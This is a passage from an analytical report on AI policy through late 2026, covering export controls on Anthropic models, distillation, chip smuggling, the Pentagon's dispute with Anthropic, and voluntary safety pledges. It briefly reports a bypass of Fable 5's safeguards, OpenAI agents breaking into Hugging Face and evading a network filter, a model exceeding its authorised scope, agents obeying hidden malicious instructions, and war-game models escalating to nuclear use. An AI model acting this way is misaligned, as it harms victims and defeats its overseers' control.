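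Anthropic says its new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business could not establish which change had satisfied officials. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order which stated that the order itself created no requirement for government approval.

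The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first of these. A shared scale could stop officials from treating every bypass as an emergency, but they would need to do some of the scoring themselves because the companies drafting the scale sell models.

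### The effect on customers and allies

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls because defenders had also lost access to the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back allies' cyber capabilities. The damage was limited because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

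Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on users' nationality, according to Mondaq. If it collects this information, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. Because American customers would keep their service, a future administration would face less opposition at home to such an order.

European politicians treated the episode as a warning about dependence. Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and that they showed why Europe needed more technology of its own. Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, reports that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. AI Frontiers' *What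 Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from politicians as different as the French centrist Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right.

At the G7 summit that week, French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition of the danger but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He asked for cooperation between the countries' security agencies and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. That money is unlikely to produce a frontier model soon.

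The order also undercut the administration's plan to make other countries rely on American AI. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, said the order showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the export programme (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarises the message to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the reversals as well as the controls, because allies cannot plan around a policy that changes every few weeks.

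### How long before open-weight models catch up

Epoch AI measures the lag as the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs equally well. It estimated a lag of about three months in October 2025 and about four months in May 2026. In late 2024, using a different method, it had estimated about a year. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months. Both 2026 estimates are well below the upper limit of a year that Bengio gave in late 2025.

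Suppose defenders start using a closed model to find flaws on day 0, and attackers get an equally good open-weight model after 120 or 210 days. Defenders are safe from a flaw if they have installed the repair by then.

| Time from discovery to installed repair | Attackers wait 120 days | Attackers wait 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Defenders close flaws they find in the first 90 days | Defenders close flaws they find in the first 180 days |
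| 90 days | Defenders close flaws they find in the first 30 days | Defenders close flaws they find in the first 120 days |
| 180 days | Every flaw stays open for at least 60 days | Defenders close flaws they find in the first 30 days |
| 3 years | Every flaw stays open for at least 975 days | Every flaw stays open for at least 885 days |

For an organisation that needs 90 days for repairs, cutting the lag from 210 to 120 days reduces the useful searching time from 120 days to 30. It makes little difference to an organisation that needs three years.

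An interruption in service hurts defenders for the same reason. With a 120-day lag, a foreign bank that needs 90 days for each repair has only 30 days to find flaws if it is to fix them in time. A bank relying on Mythos 5 would have lost at least 18 of those days to the June suspension. Chinese developers could keep working on their own models during the suspension.

The estimates describe models in general, but attackers don't need a model that matches the best one at everything. Anthropic says an open-weight model could already do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. But developers often have stronger models in-house before releasing them. If a developer gives defenders access to such a model two months before release, their head start grows from four months to six.

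### Distillation

Distillation can shorten the lag. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model a very large number of questions and trains its own "student" model to produce similar answers. The student learns faster this way than by trial and error because the teacher's developer has already done the work of finding out what a good answer looks like.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published good evidence that a model can learn more from a stronger model's answers than from trial and error. It trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on answers from its own R1, and the model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train the models that learned from R1.

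That was legitimate, since DeepSeek owned the teacher model. American developers accuse Chinese ones of distilling American models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At GPT-5.5's output price, 16 million answers averaging 2,000 tokens each would cost just under $1 million. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of times as much.

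Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures, and the company has an interest in them because it wants stricter controls on China. The figures also don't show that distillation explains most of China's progress. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than the samples DeepSeek generated with its own model. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, says distillation almost certainly did much to help Chinese laboratories close the gap. It adds that Fable 5 slowed itself down when a user seemed to be training a student model on its outputs.

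Cutting off all foreign users would reduce distillation, but so would finding fraudulent accounts, which would burden honest customers much less. Even a perfect block would only slow Chinese developers, since they can also learn from open-weight models and from one another.

### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments have also tried to keep Chinese models out. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because the company would not properly explain what it did with Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia soon barred government bodies from using it, as did several American states.

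These bans protect official secrets, because what an employee types into DeepSeek's app goes to servers in China. They do not stop anyone from downloading the weights and running the model locally, which sends nothing to DeepSeek. A local copy still has the model's weaknesses. In September 2025 CAISI found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. That is a good reason for a ministry to avoid the model, but a ban will not stop criminals from using it to help with attacks.

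After the Fable 5 controls ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, said it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. If such a model appears, restrictions on the American model will mostly affect people who obey the law.

### Chip sales and the Nvidia affair

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions slow the training of new models and limit how many users a developer can serve. In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the policy by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chip makers of customers.

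According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. If each of Tencent's chips performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, together they could reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

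Some chips reach China illegally. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List, an administrative measure that restricts what they can buy from American suppliers and does not require a conviction.

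The case became a scandal on 29 October, when the Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied its members. Neither the affair nor the officials' reported conclusion shows that Megaspeed diverted chips or that Huang knew of it. The scandal still gave new force to bills that Congress had been considering for months.

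The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a server in a known place. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen, but a company there could still be renting it. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese users remote access to them. The MATCH Act would press the allied countries that build chipmaking machines to adopt American limits on those machines.

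Supporters want to attach these measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries back adding chip restrictions to it, but Congress had not settled the final text by the start of December. Dario Amodei has urged Congress to pass all three bills, according to The National. His company would also benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

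The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. The rule may face the same legal objection as the Fable 5 order, because the pending Remote Access Security Act would cover rented chips too.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed to talk about AI. After their summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

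An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the NSA and retaliate. American officials could explain what had happened, but only after finding out themselves. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to discover that its own agents were responsible. China might also not believe the explanation, because the NSA does break into foreign networks.

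Communication between governments also depends on both sides answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments have reached limited agreements on AI before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

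The contest over chips has continued despite the dialogue. Within two months of the announcement, the United States had restricted renting chips abroad and blacklisted Megaspeed. Talks can continue under such conditions, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War arms race. But China has little reason to discuss slowing its AI development while it thinks the main purpose of American policy is to keep it behind.

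### Protecting the delay without losing allies

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies elsewhere that are majority Chinese-owned. The June order therefore protected mainly against people who had got past those rules, for example through a front company. Anthropic had to cut off everyone else to stop them. The suspension lasted a fifth of the 90 days that many organisations might need for one repair.

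Chip controls compare favorably with an order against one American model. They affect fewer friendly customers and slow every model a Chinese developer trains, whereas the order leaves those developers free to carry on. But America cannot enforce chip controls alone. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, other essential equipment comes from Japan, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. If America switches off its allies' software without warning, it will find it harder to persuade them to give up sales to China.

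Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with proportionate emergency powers, and eventually wants allies to recognise one another's reviews. Such an agency could have ordered Anthropic to block Amazon's technique by a deadline while the service kept running. If German and American officials accepted each other's reviews, a German bank would be less likely to lose access to a model overnight. Washington would need to be able to trust its allies' reviews, because a front company in Frankfurt could otherwise get the same access as the bank.

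## Who sets the terms when the military buys commercial models

In the winter of 2025–26, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the department tried to exclude the company from all military work.

### How a model reaches a classified network

An intelligence analyst can't paste secrets into an ordinary chatbot, because the conversation would pass through the developer's servers. Instead, the developer gives a copy of the model to a cloud company or defence contractor, which runs it on computers the government has approved for secret data. Amazon and Microsoft operate clouds for classified work. In November 2024 the contractor Palantir announced that it would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud.

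The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the deployment of Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see what anyone asks it, change it or shut it down. To update it, the company must train a replacement and submit it for testing.

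Anthropic can still influence the model's use by training it to refuse certain tasks and by attaching a usage policy, a list of limits that the customer accepts in the contract. Claude's commercial version also has filters that can intervene in a conversation, but Claude Gov has only a monitoring tool, whose results Anthropic cannot see. If a military user broke the usage policy, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from the press or an insider.

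### The main contracts

| When | Supplier | What the government bought | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Palantir | More of the Maven Smart System, software that helps commanders find targets and plan operations | New ceiling of about $1.3 billion |
| Mid-2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Trials of AI across the department | Up to $200 million each |
| August 2025 | Palantir | Software and data services for the Army over ten years | Up to $10 billion |
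| August 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access for federal agencies | A nominal $1 for the first year |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and xAI | Use on classified networks | No public figure |

Most of these amounts are spending ceilings. The department committed only about $2 million when it signed its $200 million agreement with OpenAI. Palantir's contracts are much larger because they cover the software that connects a model to maps, sensors and military databases. A developer therefore often depends on a contractor to reach military users.

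### How Anthropic and the department fell out

In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Both bans had always been in Anthropic's terms with the department, including when the department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

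On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the dispute escalated after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The California court found little evidence about the episode. An unnamed Anthropic executive had made a remark to a contractor, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

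Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the two limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

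At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth soon added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic later estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the full value of its agreement with the department.

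Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The next day Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington, DC.

### Two laws and two rulings

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
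| What that person might do | Sabotage, add a function maliciously or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add a function maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael first claimed that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might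 supply a sabotaged update. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin permanently blocked the measures but did not require the department to buy from Anthropic.

The appeals court was considering a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that by training Claude to refuse some tasks, Anthropic manipulates how the product works, even if "with noble intentions". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had discussed a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude and worked with Anthropic to solve the problem. That weakens the incident as evidence about Claude Gov. But a commander would still want to know whether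 a model might refuse a lawful order, whatever the contract allowed.

The courts applied different laws, which explains why only one required a hostile motive. They also disagreed about the government's motive, which the difference in law does not explain. Lin concluded that officials had acted because of Anthropic's speech, whereas the appeals court found that they had acted because the company rejected a contract term.

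The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" could cover many suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without protection. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent, which would exclude such a company.

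On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Morse expects the D.C. Circuit to rehear this one because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

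In the meantime, the department can still exclude Anthropic under the second law, but this exclusion is narrower than the one Hegseth announced in February. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The restriction applies only to work for the department, so a company that builds radars for the Navy could still use Claude for an unrelated civilian customer.

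### Who decides what is lawful

The government mainly argues that elected officials, unlike vendors, are accountable for a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. If every developer set its own limits, an operation that used models from three developers might have to follow three sets of rules.

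Anthropic argues that it knows better than its customers what its models can do. It told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for mass surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. An aircraft maker tells an air force how fast a plane can safely fly, but the air force decides where to fly it. Anthropic's argument is a good one against autonomous weapons for now, though it would no longer hold if a later model proved reliable. Its objection to surveillance is partly moral, and technical knowledge gives a developer no special authority on moral questions.

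The law also leaves more room for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons than the word "lawful" suggests. American agencies have bought phone-location records from data brokers without a warrant, reasoning that the Supreme Court's 2018 limits on getting such records from phone companies do not apply to purchases. An agency could have a model combine these records with public posts to describe the movements and friendships of millions of people, and each step might be legal. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite that directive itself, and the June 2026 memorandum ordered an update.

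Both sides have conceded a lot. Amodei accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that is true, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the department little in practice, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a supplier may put such limits in a contract at all.

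Michael has since described the disagreement more broadly, saying in November that Anthropic also forbids using its software for weapons development and "battlefield management applications", as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. RedState, however, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic has permitted. Anthropic dropped most of its earlier restrictions during the talks, so Michael may have been referring to terms it had already offered to give up.

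If Congress set the limits, as the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen wants, they would apply to every supplier and would not disappear when a contract ended. Until it does, a vendor's terms are among the few limits on otherwise legal surveillance, but they are weak because an agency can switch to a supplier without them.

### What other developers accepted

Hours after the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Its published terms allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They barred the department from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. The company also kept its models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared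 staff, which gives it more practical control than Anthropic has over Claude Gov.

In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI has since described its limits more firmly, stating in its principles of 8 July that its military contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast. But if the contract still ties the weapons ban to department policy, the Pentagon could narrow the ban by changing that policy. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, which would remove that weakness. xAI agreed to all lawful uses in February without demanding similar exceptions.

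Officials have also tried to extend the principle beyond the military. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a standard clause that would let the government use AI systems for any lawful purpose. The clause would bar a system from refusing requests on the basis of its vendor's own policies. Changing a contract does not remove refusals trained into a model's weights, so a developer might have to train and test a separate version for the government. Officials would also have to distinguish refusals based on company policy from those that reflect a model's inability to do the job.

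In November 2026 OpenAI entered a partnership with NATO. "Lawful" is harder to define there because the alliance's 32 members have different laws. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the European members but not the United States or Canada. A contract that permitted all lawful uses would have to specify whose law applied, especially if an American officer and a German one shared a system. OpenAI wrote its July principles about its Pentagon contracts, so they do not resolve this question. European members would also depend on American export policy, which cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June.

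### Reliability in planning and targeting

Public evidence about how well language models perform in war is limited because most military tests and operational records are secret. The best-known experiments are war games. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons.

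Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Both studies show that planners should be wary of a model's advice in a crisis, particularly if they trust it only because of tests on routine staff work. Neither shows that a model would start a war, since a game has no real victims and its rules may encourage bold moves.

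Most published figures on targeting come from image-recognition software, not language models. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in one American unit correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's software was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. That software is now old, but the figures show that accuracy can depend heavily on conditions that a test might leave out.

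Even a very accurate system can make many mistakes when targets are rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in a city are military, and a system classifies 98 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag about 20 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so half its targets will be wrong. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of those mistakes, about two civilian vehicles will stay on the list. If the reviewer has only a few seconds for each vehicle and catches three in ten, about 14 will stay on it.

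The military says it used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and that people made the final decisions. How well this protects civilians depends on how much time and independent information those people had. An officer who sees only the model's summary may repeat its mistakes. The department could provide better evidence of this protection, without revealing targets, by publishing how often reviewers reject a model's suggestions and how often later investigations show the reviewers were wrong.

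### Depending on a few suppliers

The break with Anthropic showed how slowly a military can change models. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove the company's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the department was still moving its classified work to other models and expected to finish by October. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Michael said in November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

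Switching models takes time because the new one needs security approval and testing. Instructions that worked well with the old model may work badly with the new one, and staff have to learn its typical mistakes. The six-month transition also put the government in an awkward position in court, because it called Anthropic's products a danger while still using them.

A supplier's withdrawal would affect the military differently depending on who runs the model. Anthropic could stop supplying new versions of Claude Gov, but it could not switch off copies already running, so the military would fall behind gradually. A developer that hosts the model itself could end the service at once, which the June memorandum tries to prevent.

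Using several suppliers makes the military less likely to lose all its models at once, but more likely to face some disruption. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are independent, a military with three suppliers has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing all of them and a 27 per cent chance of losing at least one. The causes may not be independent, because several models can run on the same cloud. Extra suppliers help only if the military has already tested each one on the same work and can switch quickly.

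Four frontier developers received the $200 million agreements in 2025, and excluding Anthropic left three. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. Such fears might lead companies to charge more or avoid defence work. Companies might also say less about their models' faults, since Anthropic's warnings about what Claude could not do reliably were part of the dispute that led to its exclusion.

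## Whether safety promises survive competition without the force of law

Anthropic kept two limits on military use and lost Pentagon work, while OpenAI and xAI accepted looser terms. A developer that delays a model to make it safer also risks losing customers to rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

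### Two companies and one decision

Suppose companies A and B have each built a model that needs three more months of safety work. If both wait, each earns 60. If both release now, each earns 40, because faults in the models lead to lawsuits and frighten customers. If only one releases now, it earns 90 and the other earns 20.

A earns 30 more by releasing if B waits, and 20 more if B releases, so A releases whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each gets 40 instead of the 60 it would get if both waited.

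| Change to the example | A's earnings if B waits | A's earnings if B releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 by waiting, 90 by releasing | 20 by waiting, 40 by releasing | Both release |
| Expected penalty of 25 for releasing | 60 or 65 | 20 or 15 | One waits and one releases |
| Expected penalty of 35 for releasing | 60 or 55 | 20 or 5 | Both wait |
| Customers worth 35 leave a company that releases for one that waits | 60 or 55 | 55 or 40 | Both wait |
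| Shared audit that catches 8 breaches in 10 | 60 or 50 | 36 or 40 | Both wait if each trusts the other to start |

The expected penalty has to exceed the 30 that a company gains by releasing alone. If officials catch only half of all violations, a fine of 70 gives an expected penalty of 35.

The audit deters cheating without a fine. Each company promises to delay its release as long as an auditor confirms that the other is waiting. If the auditor catches a breach in time, the other company releases too, and the company that cheated earns only 40. When the auditor catches eight breaches in ten, cheating earns 50 on average, which is less than a company earns by keeping its promise. If the auditor caught fewer than six in ten, cheating would earn more.

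Customers can have the same effect as a penalty, but only if they can tell which model is safer and care enough to switch. Amodei believes employees exert similar pressure. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

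Real companies make this decision repeatedly, which should help them keep their safety promises. A company that breaks its promise gains 30 once but loses 20 in every later round if its rival stops cooperating, so it is worse off after two more rounds. That reasoning fails if a company expects its next model to put it permanently ahead, as some developers think recursive self-improvement might.

### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

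Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended the vagueness of early safety frameworks, arguing that nobody yet understood the risks well. He thought companies should publish early versions, notice what went wrong and keep revising them. But a company that is free to revise its framework can also drop promises that are expensive to keep.

In the 2023 first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional pledge in February 2026, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

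There is a reasonable case for the change, because a developer that paused alone might leave the most advanced work to less careful developers without making anyone safer. However, Amodei himself says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise that depends on a significant lead may almost never apply.

Anthropic's written policy was a poor guide to what the company did next. It began holding back Mythos in the same month that it weakened its promise. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had kept the model from general release until June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

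Amodei argued in June 2025 that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety practices as models grew more powerful, and that legal incentives might become necessary (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). He was blunter in his November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks developers have not fully kept even their recent promise to admit embedded evaluators. They have let evaluators in but have not given them all the access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

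### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI paused work several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the breach forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its models for deployment. It kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI paused more work after another agent got past a network filter on 20 September.

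The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, so OpenAI passed up an early chance to respond to a competitor.

These decisions are good evidence that a developer will stop when it can see the danger to itself. OpenAI had less to gain from carrying on because another break-in would have brought it more investigations and lawsuits. The decisions are weaker evidence that a company would stop when only outsiders were in danger, or before anything had gone wrong.

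Zvi reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, only about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the model's predecessor. OpenAI published a system card, its own account of the new models' capabilities and risks. The company had both set the standard for release and decided that the models met it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is a better test of voluntary restraint because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training its next model, from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

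Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company is holding back some general releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a complete six-week stop would now lose as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year earlier. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that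 Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, which recovers some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. However, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. A false statement there would expose it to legal action, so the prospectus gives investors stronger, though still indirect, evidence of the delay than the essay alone. The 14-day limit that Anthropic is trying on itself has no similar support. It exempts safety work, and the company decides what counts as safety work.

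Anthropic's competitors did not delay their models. Google's last model of the autumn, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61 on an index of model ability published by the firm Artificial Analysis. Zvi puts it one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic was therefore already selling the highest-scoring of the three when it announced the delay. The delay will have a commercial cost later if a rival releases its next model before Anthropic does.

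### Promises after a stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. A listing can make restraint harder, since investors expect growth. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

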